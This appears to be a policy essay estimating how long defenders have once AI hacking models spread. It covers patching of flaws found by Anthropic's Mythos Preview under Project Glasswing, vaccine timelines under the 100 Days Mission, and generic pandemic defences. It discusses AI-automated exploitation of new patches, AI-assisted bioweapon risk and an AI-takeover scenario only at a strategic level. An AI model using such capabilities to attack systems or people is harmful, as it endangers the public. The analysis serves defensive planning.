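In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic committed to the evaluators and that Sam Altman promised OpenAI would do the same. Neither promise delays a model by any fixed amount. Tom's Hardware noted that Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 soon after the appeal.

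Another objection is that pauses store up unused computing power. Chip factories keep working while training stops, so the first run afterwards can be much larger, and progress may then jump. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* gives this as a reason slowing down could be more dangerous than continuing. The size of the effect depends on the length of the pause. If the computing power available for the largest runs grows 4.5-fold a year, it grows by only about 6% during a two-week pause. After a one-year pause it is 4.5 times what it was before, and after a two-year pause about 20 times, unless companies also buy fewer chips. One reader of the essay thought that chip production might be easier to slow than software, because it depends on a fragile supply chain.

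The essay also argues that time during a takeoff is worth more than time before it, because researchers can then study very capable systems directly and governments tend to regulate what they have already seen. Another reader guessed that a pause would add six months now but remove three later, because better chips would keep arriving while work on algorithms stopped. If so, a pause is worthwhile only if a later month is worth less than two months now. A later month may well be worth more than that for research on controlling advanced AI, and one commenter put the ratio at ten. The ratio is probably much lower for hardening, since a hospital can replace its old computers just as well before the takeoff as during it.

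Amodei has asked for an extra year or two. Mythos-level hacking took five months to spread, so the extra time would give defenders a total of 17 to 29 months after the first dangerous model. That is enough to prepare a defence that takes one year, and possibly one that takes two. Defenders would get that time against criminals only if the developers of open-weight models slowed down as well.

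## How quickly can software be secured?

About five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, anyone could download a model with similar hacking ability. Developers can fix a single flaw well within that time, but fixing thousands takes far longer, and a fix protects nobody until the people who run the software install it.

Mythos Preview, for example, found a flaw in wolfSSL, a free encryption library that runs on billions of devices. According to *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's progress report on its programme of that name, an attacker could have used the flaw to set up a fake bank website that looked entirely genuine. The wolfSSL developers have since fixed it. That required finding, confirming and reporting the flaw, then writing a fix. Testing, releasing and installing the fix take more time and involve more people.

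### From discovery to protection

Finding flaws used to be the slow part of securing software, but AI has made it much faster. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an older Claude model. Mythos Preview also found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security.

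Someone then has to confirm that each flaw is real and judge how serious it is. Anthropic sends possible flaws in *open-source* software, whose code anyone can read and reuse, to six outside security firms. They reproduce each flaw, rate its severity and write a report. Anthropic says this human review limits how fast the whole process can go. By 2 November 2026, the firms had reviewed 6,376 of 37,966 possible flaws.

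The report goes privately to the project's *maintainers*, who are often volunteers. By convention, the finder publishes the details 90 days after discovery or, if a fix comes out within that time, about 45 days after the fix. Keeping a flaw secret protects users only while nobody else finds it. The developers of OpenSSH, a widely used remote-login tool, have several times seen AI tools find a flaw that another researcher then found independently. They now plan to release fixes more often instead of saving them up, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026).

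Maintainers can write some fixes quickly. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) describes how the maintainers of aiohttp, a networking library, wrote and merged eight fixes within hours. Anthropic reported an average repair time of two weeks for serious flaws that Mythos Preview found. The true average is probably longer, because this figure excludes flaws that nobody has fixed yet.

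Organisations often take time to test an update before installing it everywhere, because a bad fix can cause an outage. After an update in April 2026, some Windows servers could get stuck restarting, and Microsoft had to issue emergency corrections, according to Help Net Security's *May 2026 Patch Tuesday forecast* (2026). Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026) reported that Canonical, the company behind the Ubuntu operating system, now lets paying customers install AI-written patches before its engineers finish reviewing them. These customers can get patches sooner, but they have to do the testing themselves.

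Many companies release fixes on a schedule. Oracle has moved from quarterly to monthly releases, which cuts the longest wait for a finished fix from three months to one. Companies can move faster in an emergency. Hackaday reported that when news of a serious Java flaw leaked in November 2026, Oracle and the OpenJDK project released fixes that afternoon.

Installing the fix involves the most people. To fix the Java flaw, an organisation has to replace Java everywhere it runs, including the copies packaged inside other applications, and many firms' software component scanners won't find it. For wolfSSL, each device manufacturer has to include the new version in its own update, which device owners then have to install. Cogent, a security vendor, refers to a 60-day remediation cycle, though it has a commercial interest in making existing methods look slow. By contrast, the US Cybersecurity and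 Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) gave federal agencies three days to patch an OpenSSH flaw that attackers were already using.

Suppose a flaw takes two weeks to fix, the fix waits a month for the next scheduled release, and users then need 45 days to install it. The whole process takes about three months. With a same-day fix and a three-day deadline for installing it, the process takes less than a week. Both timelines would fit within even a six-month window.

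The number of flaws makes software difficult to secure quickly. Microsoft fixed about 100 a month in 2025, but more than 1,400 in October 2026, a record, and nearly 1,100 that November. Hackaday pointed out that the administrators who must test and install all these fixes are in an unenviable position.

### What Project Glasswing found and fixed

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 to let defenders use Mythos Preview before attackers had anything similar. Its launch partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Partners could scan their own code and the open-source code they relied on.

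The company committed up to $100 million in credits for using the model and donated $4 million to open-source security organisations. The donation was small next to the credits, given that human time soon became the bottleneck, though partners could also use the credits to help write fixes. In March, Anthropic and six other technology companies had provided $12.5 million to help maintainers sort the growing number of reports and fix the flaws, according to the Atlantic Council.

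In June, Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations, reportedly including Samsung and NATO (9to5Mac, 2026). Anthropic estimated that, for most of these partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. In October it moved Glasswing's members into a wider programme that gives approved security professionals access to its most capable models.

By 22 May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity. That day, Anthropic opened a public dashboard for its separate scans of open-source software. At first, 1,596 vulnerabilities had been reported to 281 projects, and 97 of those vulnerabilities were known to be patched (Coopersmith, 2026, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*). *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (Help Net Security, 2026) gives the numbers for the steps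 before reporting. Anthropic (2026) updated the dashboard on 2 November.

| Open-source findings, all severities | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by people | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 | 3,635 |
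| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

The 97 patches were all in open-source projects, but the 10,000 serious flaws include flaws in the partners' own software, so the two figures don't give the share of flaws patched. Anthropic didn't publish a matching count of the partners' fixes. By May, open-source maintainers had patched 6% of the reported flaws, and 14% (75 of 530) of those rated high or critical. The patches covered 0.4% of all possible open-source flaws, most of which nobody had checked.

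Not all of the reported flaws had been confirmed first, because some maintainers asked for raw findings. By May, Anthropic had sent them 1,129 reports without outside review.

The patched share also looks low when many of the reports are recent. If a company reports 100 flaws a week and maintainers fix each one eight weeks later, only 200 of the 1,000 reported flaws (20%) are fixed after ten weeks, even though every fix arrived on time. If the company had doubled its reports in the last two weeks, the share would be 17%. Anthropic gave this as one reason for the low figure in May, when many reports were still within the 90-day period.

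By November this explained much less, because every report counted in May was at least 164 days old. Even if all 629 patches had been for those 1,596 reports, maintainers would have patched only 39% of them. Anthropic later found that many of its reports were duplicates (Anthropic, *About this dashboard*, 2026). If a quarter of the May reports were duplicates, maintainers could have patched at most just over half of the rest. Maintainers had probably also fixed some flaws without announcing it, and some reports did not describe real vulnerabilities.

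Between May and November, the number of reports rose by 3,491 and the number of patches by 532, which is more than six new reports for every patch. At that rate of about 23 patches a week, maintainers would need nearly four years to fix the 4,458 reported flaws that remained, even if nobody reported any more. This is a rough indication of the backlog rather than a forecast, because many of those flaws may never need a fix.

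Companies can fix their own code much faster than open-source software gets fixed. In three weeks, customers of a separate Anthropic product used Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model, to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. Anthropic attributed the difference largely to companies being able to change their own code directly, whereas open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers and private reporting. Anthropic didn't say how serious the vulnerabilities were, but since customers patched so many, organising the work seems to be a bigger obstacle than writing the patches.

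### Maintainers and critics

Several maintainers told Anthropic they were severely short of capacity, and some asked it to report flaws more slowly so they had time to design patches. The case for slowing down is weaker if other people can find the same flaws. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, thought someone else would probably have found and reported the flaws Anthropic sent him.

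Stenberg is nevertheless one of Glasswing's best-informed critics. After the first Mythos scan of curl, Stenberg (2026), in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, reported a single confirmed vulnerability and called the launch "an amazingly successful marketing stunt". curl was also receiving vulnerability reports from other sources. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026*, wrote that the number of confirmed vulnerabilities waiting for curl's next release had risen from 13 to 18 in a week. In October his team brought a release forward by a few weeks to fix a serious flaw, and planned to fix 21 others in the same release, according to Stenberg (2026), in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*.

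In November Anthropic sent curl another 45 supposed vulnerabilities. Curl's maintainers confirmed five, all of low severity. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs, and one was completely wrong because its suggested change would have created the vulnerability it described. Stenberg writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the reports were of high quality but too readily classed bugs as vulnerabilities. The maintainers still had 41 real problems to deal with, and eleven were unresolved when he wrote. Many reports included suggested patches, but people usually had to study the long reports and write the fix themselves.

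In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) objected to the lack of evidence. He found "something fishy about the data", asked why almost none of the flaws had patches, and complained that Anthropic expected people to trust it. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities.

Anthropic had already attributed the few patches and missing details to the 90-day period, uncounted fixes and overloaded maintainers. It also publishes a digital fingerprint of each open-source finding it has reported or plans to report, so that outsiders can later check that it hasn't altered the details. The fingerprints partly answer Schneier, but they don't help anyone check the partners' 10,000 flaws. His claim about other models was too strong, given that he hadn't seen the data. In AISI's tests, Mythos Preview had been the first model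 to complete both simulated attacks.

In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) of the security company VulnCheck compared severity ratings for flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of these flaws high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that severe. He also found 18 flaws that developers had patched before Anthropic reported them.

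*Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) reports that Garrity's November analysis found 217 fixes in Anthropic's public ledger of findings, compared with 629 on its dashboard. Excluding 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn findings, the ledger had 5,276 entries, about 4% of them fixed. The mismatch may arise because the ledger shows a flaw's details only after the disclosure period ends. But since Garrity's previous count, the dashboard total had risen by 208 and the ledger total by only 15, and a delay of a few weeks may not explain all of that difference.

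Anthropic did not respond to the magazine before publication. In October it had said it lacked the people to check all its findings, and it launched a scanner that lets maintainers request a scan and sort through the results themselves. Garrity pointed out that this passes the work to the maintainers.

The critics are right that counting flaws exaggerates how much safer software has become. But they also accept that AI finds real flaws, and attackers need only a few unfixed ones.

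### How much time attackers leave

In May 2026, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimated that METR's time horizon, measured at an 80% success rate, doubles every 4.2 months. On AISI's own cyber tasks, the newest models were ahead of the earlier trend. If maintainers release a fix near the end of the 90 days and users take another 45 days to install it, the flaw stays unpatched for about 135 days. At the rate AISI estimated, the length of tasks AI can complete doubles in that time.

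Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit supported by leading AI companies, told a US congressional subcommittee that the new hacking ability was not a jump (Meserole 2026, *The AI Security Landscape*). He noted that researchers had predicted in early 2025 that models would score 87% on a software-engineering test a year later. The leading models at the start of 2026 scored about 80%, and Mythos scored 93%. This is weak evidence against a jump in hacking, because the test measures general coding and its scores are capped at 100%. Mythos beat the prediction by only six points, but it failed about half as many tasks as predicted (7% instead of 13%).

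His examples of earlier discoveries are more useful because they show that defenders had some warning. In the summer of 2024, an AI agent found and patched a flaw in the database SQLite, and in August 2025 Google said its own agent had found 20 new vulnerabilities. Someone who started preparing in August 2025 would have had eight months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and about 13 before an open-weight model matched it.

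By 2026, CSIS, a Washington think tank, was urging every organisation that uses business software to strengthen its defences "ideally in the next few months". Its report, *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, said most assessments suggested that China already had comparable models or would have them in slightly less than a year. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, discussed on a Risky Business podcast why faster patching would give organisations only limited protection.

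Releasing a fix can put people who don't install it at greater risk, because it also alerts attackers to the flaw. Help Net Security reported in November that Google had found at least one operation in which AI turned newly released patches into working attacks without human help. A 45-day installation period is far too long against such an attacker.

Attackers sometimes exploit a flaw before a patch exists. Google found that a suspected Chinese espionage group had used a flaw in VMware's vCenter software since at least early September, more than two months before Broadcom released a fix.

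Attackers use only a small proportion of known flaws, however. By mid-November, only around 200 of the roughly 95,000 vulnerabilities given an official identifier in 2026 had appeared on CISA's list of those known to be exploited. An organisation that cannot install every patch could start with those, which average about four a week. The number of exploited vulnerabilities did not grow year on year in the first half of 2026, despite the surge in reports, according to VulnCheck figures discussed in Open Source Security (2026).

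Neither figure is very reassuring about the months ahead. CISA adds a flaw to its list only after someone has noticed an attack, which is too late for the first victims. The first half of 2026 also ended before GLM-5.3 made Mythos-level hacking available to everyone.

### What patches can't reach

Some machines will not get a patch. In November SonicWall told customers still using an older generation of its firewalls to replace them immediately. Manufacturers can extend support, as Microsoft did when it continued free Windows 10 updates until October 2027, but this only helps people who install the updates.

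Replacing equipment is slow because much of it lasts for decades. Some connected devices run for 20 years. If their owners replaced them at a steady rate, 95% of the old devices would still be in place after a one-year window and 85% after a three-year window. Fewer would remain if owners replaced some early.

CSIS singles out the ageing networks and industrial control systems of water and electricity utilities as fragile. These systems operate physical equipment, so updating them may require interrupting a service people depend on. Meserole expects small operators in water, energy, healthcare and local government to be especially exposed.

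Operators may be able to protect their systems fastest by means other than patching. Anthropic recommends safer default settings, a second proof of identity at login and detailed activity logs, all of which help even when a patch is late. Operators could also disconnect old equipment from the internet, though they would then have to manage it on site.

Other remedies would prevent flaws instead of repairing them one at a time. *Memory-safe* programming languages, such as Rust, rule out many common errors in how programs use memory. Meserole suggests that AI could rewrite old software in such languages. Stenberg describes an attempt in which AI agents converted curl's 185,000 lines of C code into 340,000 lines of Rust in a little over three weeks, for a claimed $8,600.

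That makes a rewrite look feasible even in a short takeoff, but the result was already out of date. During those three weeks, curl's developers had fixed about 200 bugs that the copy still contained. Stenberg also estimates that a memory-safe language would have prevented only 14 of the 81 vulnerabilities (17%) that the project had confirmed in 2026. The share may be higher in other projects. Users would still have to test the new version and switch to it, as with any other update.

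*Formal verification* can rule out more kinds of error. Engineers describe exactly what a program should do and prove mathematically that the code does it. AI might speed up the proofs, but a proof covers only what the description includes. Verifying curl would require describing the correct behaviour of a program that its developers have been changing for 30 years.

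## How quickly can the world defend itself against a new pathogen?

A hospital can install a finished software patch within days. A vaccine against a new disease takes much longer, even when almost everything goes well. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the Covid-19 virus on 11 January 2020, and the UK authorised the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine on 2 December, 326 days later. By then there had been almost 70 million recorded cases and 1.6 million deaths. CEPI's *Delivering Pandemic Vaccines in 100 Days* (2022) examines how developers managed this and what would make them faster. (CEPI, the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, is an international body that funds vaccines against epidemic diseases.)

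About half of the world's people had received a dose of a Covid-19 vaccine by early November 2021, nearly 22 months after the virus's sequence came out. In low-income countries the share was about 4%. A one-year window is therefore long enough to get a Covid-style vaccine authorised, but of the windows considered earlier, only the three-year one is long enough to get a dose to half the world's people.

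### How the Covid-19 vaccines came so fast

Developers normally work through a fixed order of steps. After laboratory and animal tests, they check the vaccine's safety in a few volunteers (Phase I), study doses and immune responses in more (Phase II), and then find out whether vaccinated people fall ill less often than others (Phase III). Large-scale manufacturing usually waits for the results. The two fastest vaccines to win approval from a strict regulator went through these steps as follows, counting from the day the sequence came out:

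| Step | Pfizer-BioNTech | Moderna |
|---|---|---|
| First volunteer injected | 23 April 2020 (day 103) | 16 March 2020 (day 65) |
| Phase III begins | 27 July 2020 (day 198) | 27 July 2020 (day 198) |
| First authorisation | 2 December 2020 (day 326) | 18 December 2020 (day 342) |

Phase III took about four months, whereas such trials typically take 26 to 48 months. Regulators reviewed the results in under a month instead of a year. Companies also cut the idle time between steps, such as waiting for a committee to meet, from about 12 months to less than three weeks. They had a head start because research on SARS and MERS, two related coronaviruses, had already shown which viral protein to target and how to stabilise it.

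The US government launched Operation Warp Speed in May 2020 to take over much of the financial risk of producing vaccines early. It paid for factories and ordered doses while the trials were still running. A company would normally avoid this, because it has to throw the doses away if the vaccine fails. But if mass production and the final trial each take four months, doing both at once allows the first large deliveries to arrive four months sooner without shortening the trial. Warp Speed backed six vaccines. If each had had an independent 50% chance of working, the chance that at least one worked would have been 98%. Companies elsewhere also started production early. AstraZeneca, for example, began commercial-scale production in early summer 2020, during Phase II.

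Warp Speed was less successful at vaccinating people. US officials had hoped to vaccinate 20 million people by the end of 2020. About 2.8 million had received a dose by then, although the government had distributed more than 12 million doses.

### What the 100 Days Mission counts

CEPI's response to Covid was a goal: vaccines should be ready for first authorisation and large-scale manufacturing within 100 days of recognising a pandemic threat. The G7 and the G20 both endorsed it in 2021. The wider 100 Days Mission also covers tests and treatments. According to IPPS's *100 Days Mission Implementation Report* (2026), success means having approved rapid tests for use at the point of care, a first treatment with emergency authorisation, and an authorised vaccine that factories are prepared to produce at scale. (IPPS, the International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat, tracks progress towards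 the goal.)

Sources differ on when the 100 days begin. CEPI's *The 100 Days Mission* starts the clock when someone identifies the threat. CEPI's *What will it take?* counts from the release of the Covid sequence, and calculates that a vaccine 100 days later would have arrived in April 2020, when there had been just over 2 million cases. IPPS's *Day 15 of the 100 Days Mission Ebola Clock* (2026) counts from the day the World Health Organization (WHO) declares an international emergency. WHO did that for Covid on 30 January 2020, so the vaccine that took 326 days from the sequence's release took 307 days by this count.

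A 19-day difference is small, but the delay before day 0 can last months. In the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014–16, the first report reached WHO about three months after the first case, and WHO declared an emergency 138 days after that. A 100-day response counted from the declaration would have begun more than seven months after the outbreak did.

The mission also stops before most people get a vaccine. The Center for Global Development, a think tank, has called for a "second 100 days mission" to cover mass production and delivery. Africanews' *Fairer vaccine sharing could save millions in next pandemic, study finds* (2026) describes a model of an influenza pandemic in which faster vaccine development cut deaths from 58.5 million to 23.9 million. Sharing doses by population rather than ability to pay saved another 2.7 million lives, and greater public confidence in vaccines saved 1.9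 million. But fairer sharing raised deaths in rich countries from 2.4 million to 3.9 million, so the governments that control most of the doses would have a strong reason to refuse.

### The hundred days, step by step

CEPI estimated in 2022 that a developer who combined the best existing methods could produce an authorised vaccine in about 250 days. The estimate assumed that scientists had already studied a related virus and that the regulator still required Phase III results. Reaching 100 days requires doing much of the work before the outbreak and approving the vaccine on less evidence.

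| Step | Planned time | What must exist beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Adapt a prototype vaccine and make the first doses | about 5 weeks | Tested prototypes for each dangerous virus family; factories on standby |
| Test it in a rapidly growing group of volunteers | about 8 weeks | Trial sites with trained staff and agreed protocols; laboratories that can measure immune responses quickly |
| Approve it for the people at highest risk | about 1 week | Rules on how much immune evidence is enough |

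As in the vaccine example Yudkowsky and Christiano discussed, faster design would save little time, because Moderna designed its Covid vaccine in only 36 hours, according to CEPI's *100 Days into the Bundibugyo response* (2026). AI has saved more time on paperwork. Pfizer used it to clean its trial data and had the database ready 22 hours after the last entries, instead of the typical three to six weeks. Companies also used predictive models to place trial sites where cases were about to rise. AI-assisted design may matter more before an outbreak, when researchers still need to make prototypes for many virus families.

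The testing step is harder to shorten. A full immune response takes 14 to 21 days to appear. If a vaccine requires two doses three weeks apart, and researchers measure the response two weeks after the second, even the first volunteer's result takes five weeks. CEPI hopes scientists will find earlier signs in the blood that a vaccine is working, and AI might help find them.

Phase III has a different constraint because enough volunteers have to catch the disease. Pfizer's main result rested on 170 cases, 162 of them in the placebo group. If one in 1,000 unvaccinated volunteers falls ill each month, a placebo group of 20,000 produces 20 cases a month and takes eight months to reach 160. The wait is shorter if researchers recruit more volunteers or the epidemic gets worse.

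The 100-day plan avoids this wait by approving the vaccine for high-risk groups on immune evidence, while the trial continues. China and Russia did something similar with Covid vaccines, which they authorised on days 193 and 213 respectively, without Phase III results. WHO later listed the Chinese one for emergency use. But this approach has risks. US regulators approved Ixchiq, a vaccine against the mosquito-borne disease chikungunya, on antibody evidence in 2023, and suspended it in August 2025 after serious adverse events, mostly in people over 65. CEPI says the 100-day approach should go ahead only with the right safeguards. For a disease that kills half of those it infects, many people would accept a much larger risk than they would for chikungunya.

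### A real test: the Ebola outbreak of 2026

On 17 May 2026, WHO declared an emergency over an outbreak of Bundibugyo virus in the Democratic Republic of Congo and Uganda. The virus is a rare relative of the one behind most Ebola outbreaks, and it had no approved vaccine. IPPS publicly counted the days against its 100-day target.

| Day | Event |
|---|---|
| −12 | First cases reported to WHO |
| 3 | CEPI has activated six networks of laboratories, manufacturers and trial specialists |
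| 14 | CEPI has funded three vaccines |
| 68 | First volunteer receives the vaccine from Oxford University and the Serum Institute of India |
| 79 | First volunteers receive Moderna's vaccine |
| 100 | No approved vaccine |
| 197 | Efficacy testing of the Oxford vaccine begins in Congo |
| 229–259 (January 2027) | First efficacy results expected |

The early steps went quickly. New Vision's *First person vaccinated during trial of new Ebola jab* (2026) quotes an Oxford researcher as saying the vaccine had gone from concept to clinic in eight weeks. Lurie and Kelland point out in *100 days into the Bundibugyo emergency, unprecedented speed is still not enough* that the first injection came 80 days after the first reported case, less than half the time it took in the West African epidemic.

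The mission still missed its target. At day 100, IPPS's *100 Days Mission clock · Bundibugyo ebolavirus* (2026) reported two vaccines in early trials and a treatment trial with 200 patients, the fastest randomised trial of Ebola treatments yet. WHO had listed three diagnostic tests for emergency use, but tests suited to small clinics were still under evaluation.

Production did not delay the vaccine. Once it had the materials, the Serum Institute took two weeks to make enough doses for the first trials. By the end of November it had made about 620,000 doses, according to allAfrica's *First Vaccine Designed for Bundibugyo Ebolavirus Begins Efficacy Testing in DRC* (2026). Gavi, an alliance that buys vaccines for poorer countries, had committed to buy up to 1.5 million. This repeated the Warp Speed method, and it worked. But efficacy testing began 129 days after the first injection, compared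 with 95 days for the Pfizer vaccine in 2020.

Part of the reason is the location. In Kelland's *Bundibugyo and the 100 Days Mission*, CEPI's deputy head, Aurélia Nguyen, says that more than 100 armed groups operate in the region. She adds that the world was not well enough prepared in any case. CEPI found that laboratories already had survivors' blood samples and the chemicals to test them, but arranging to move samples across borders caused delays. Access to animal tests was limited at first. The 100-day plan also depends on measuring immune responses rapidly, which no one could yet do.

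There was also a stockpiled vaccine, Ervebo, but nobody knew whether to use it. It protects against the more common Ebola virus, and Gavi holds 500,000 doses. WHO's advisers decided against prioritising it in May, then reversed their position on 31 July when new data suggested that it might also work against Bundibugyo. Yeni Şafak's *DRC begins trial testing Ebola jab against Bundibugyo* reports that its trial began only in October. During the outbreak, CEPI paid for four studies of whether antibodies from existing Ebola vaccines recognise the new virus. Stockpiled doses are much less useful when nobody has checked which threats they cover, and researchers could have done much of this work years earlier, using blood from people who had already had the vaccine.

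By the end of November the outbreak had infected more than 12,000 people. allAfrica's *Trial of Experimental Vaccine Against Deadly Bundibugyo Strain Begins* gives the death toll as 6,025. A respiratory pandemic might not follow the same timetable. Trials could go faster because more volunteers would catch the disease, rich countries would host trials, and money would be easier to find. But Ebola spreads mainly through direct contact with bodily fluids, and an airborne virus would leave less time for each of these steps.

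### How ready are the other vaccines?

Filoviruses, the family that includes Ebola, are among the threats the world is better prepared for, after more than a decade of investment. IPPS concluded in January 2026 that the 100-day target was "not yet achievable in many areas". Its *100 Days Mission Scorecard 3.0*, which tracks 13 priority diseases, found most candidate products stuck in Phase I. Ten vaccines had entered Phase I and eight had moved to Phase II, five of them for Covid, but only one, for mpox, had reached Phase III.

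The world is much better prepared for some diseases than for others. For H5N1 bird flu, there were 18 approved vaccines and six approved tests, and ten more vaccines were in trials. But many of the approved vaccines are grown in eggs, so a bird flu outbreak could disrupt their production. For Hantaan virus, which rodents carry, there were no approved products and nothing in human trials. A 100-day vaccine is much more plausible for a new flu strain than for a virus from the Hantaan family, and someone planning an attack might choose a virus that the world is less prepared for.

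Research funding for the priority diseases other than Covid fell by 29% in the 2024 financial year, excluding two diseases new to the list. Funding for Covid research fell by 18%, to $1.5 billion. Spending on adaptable technologies such as mRNA rose by $150 million, or 21%. The US government was the largest funder of these technologies and of research on 10 of the 13 diseases, but in August 2025 it cancelled 22 mRNA projects with a listed value of $500 million.

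CEPI (2026) has since announced that Ethiopia, Norway and the UK pledged $240 million in September 2026 towards its plan for 2027 to 2031. allAfrica's *Strengthening Africa's Outbreak-Ready Evidence Generation Capabilities* (2026) reports up to $8.2 million more for trial sites in West Africa that stay staffed and equipped between outbreaks. These sums are useful, but at day 100 CEPI was still $128 million short for the Bundibugyo vaccines alone. IPPS will close at the end of February 2027 and is still arranging for another body to take over its clock.

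### What happens during the hundred days

If cases double every d days and nothing slows them, then after t days they have multiplied by

2^(t/d)

If cases double every 5 days, they double 20 times in 100 days, and 10 cases become about 10 million. If they double every 10 days, they double only 10 times, and 10 cases become about 10,000. A vaccine that arrives on day 100 could still contain the slower epidemic, but in the faster one it would mostly reduce the damage.

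Real epidemics slow down because people change their behaviour and the virus runs out of people to infect. Between April and December 2020, recorded Covid cases grew about 35-fold, an average doubling time of roughly 44 days. For Bundibugyo, CEPI's *New research set to strengthen epidemic intelligence and modelling* (2026) gives just over 7,200 confirmed cases by 13 September. A rise to 12,100 by 30 November implies a doubling time of about 104 days. Both sets of figures are cumulative and miss many cases, but they show how far the simple formula can overshoot.

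The formula is still useful for comparing defences. In the faster epidemic, where cases double every 5 days, getting a vaccine 10 days sooner means there are a quarter as many cases when it arrives. Lengthening the doubling time from 5 days to 10 reduces cases on day 100 a thousand-fold. If each infected person infects two others five days later, a 29% cut in transmission is enough to do this. Each person then infects 1.41 others, and cases double every 10 days.

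### Defences that need no knowledge of the pathogen

Developers can't make a vaccine for a pathogen that nobody has seen. A warning that AI could help terrorists make a biological weapon may come months before an attack, but vaccine developers can use that time only to prepare. Masks, air filters and surveillance don't have to be designed for a particular pathogen, so people can put them in place as soon as the warning comes.

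Respirators are the simplest defence. An N95 mask has to filter out at least 95% of fine particles in a standard test, but air leaks in around the edges, so US workplace regulators assume that a properly fitted one cuts the particles the wearer breathes in by 90%. Reusable rubber respirators have the same rating and last for years if the owner replaces the filters. Equipping 50 million essential workers with them at an assumed $30 each would cost $1.5 billion, about the same as a year of Covid research funding. Making enough respirators during a pandemic is the hard part. In March 2020, US officials estimated that the country might need 3.5 billion N95s in a full-blown pandemic, and the national stockpile held about 1% of that.

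Filtering the air protects people who won't wear a mask. In a room where the air mixes well, the concentration of virus settles at

C = E/(kV)

where E is the rate at which infected people breathe out virus, V is the volume of the room, and k is how many times an hour clean air replaces the room's air. Raising k from two to eight cuts the concentration to a quarter. In a classroom of 200 cubic metres, this takes another 1,200 cubic metres of clean air an hour, or three portable filters that clean 400 each. At an assumed $250 per filter, the equipment costs $750, plus electricity and replacements. Staff can plug in a portable filter in minutes, while refitting the ventilation of a whole building may take months. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention has recommended at least five air changes an hour since 2023, which many homes and older buildings don't come close to. And filters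 do little against a cough at close range, or against diseases such as Ebola that spread by touch.

Ultraviolet light can disinfect air without a filter. In a trial at a hospital in Lima, published in 2009, Escombe and colleagues piped air from a ward of tuberculosis patients to guinea pigs. About 35% of the animals became infected when the ultraviolet lamps near the ward's ceiling were off, and 9.5% when they were on. Results in daily life have been less consistent. In the 1940s, lamps in Philadelphia classrooms seemed to slow measles, but later school trials found little effect, possibly because children also infected each other elsewhere, such as on the bus. Newer far-ultraviolet lamps can shine directly on people because their light barely penetrates skin. Few buildings have them, and researchers still need to learn more about their long-term safety and the ozone they produce.

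Surveillance affects when day 0 comes. PCR, the usual laboratory method, finds only the viruses it is set up to find. IPPS described a "critical detection gap" at the start of the 2026 outbreak, because the standard Ebola test on the widely used GeneXpert machines could not detect Bundibugyo. Sequencing all the genetic material in a sample, for example from sewage, can reveal a virus that nobody was looking for. If cases double every five days, detecting a virus when one person in 1,000 has had it, instead of one in 100, raises the alarm about 17 days earlier. Sequencing costs more when the virus is rarer in the sample. If the virus makes up one in ten million genetic fragments, a laboratory has to read about 100 million to see it ten times. A government could add sequencing at a few airports and sewage works within months, if laboratories have the machines and staff, but global coverage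 would take much longer.

DNA synthesis screening is meant to prevent an attack from starting. Companies that make DNA to order can check each sequence against a list of dangerous ones and verify who the customer is. Many large suppliers do this voluntarily, and since it is mostly software, another supplier could start within weeks. Partial coverage helps much less here than it does with air filters, which protect the children in any classroom that has them. If only half of all DNA suppliers screen their orders, a determined customer can go to the other half. Screening also does nothing against natural outbreaks, or against someone who already has a dangerous sample.

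### Can stacked defences cut transmission 10 to 20 times?

Vitalik Buterin (2025), in *My response to AI 2027*, made an optimistic estimate of what such measures could achieve together. Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, was disputing that scenario's account of an AI killing almost everyone with engineered diseases. He suggested that better air could cut airborne transmission 4-fold, that people who learned of their infection at once and quarantined could cut it 3-fold, and that boosting the immune system of the airways could cut it 1.5-fold. Multiplied together, these give

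4 × 3 × 1.5 = 18

He put the total reduction at "perhaps 10-20x", which he considered enough to stop every existing airborne disease, even measles. For measles, that is true only near the top of his range. In a population with no immunity, a person with measles infects about 12 to 18 others. An 18-fold cut lowers this to between 0.7 and 1, but a 10-fold cut leaves it between 1.2 and 1.8, so the disease keeps spreading.

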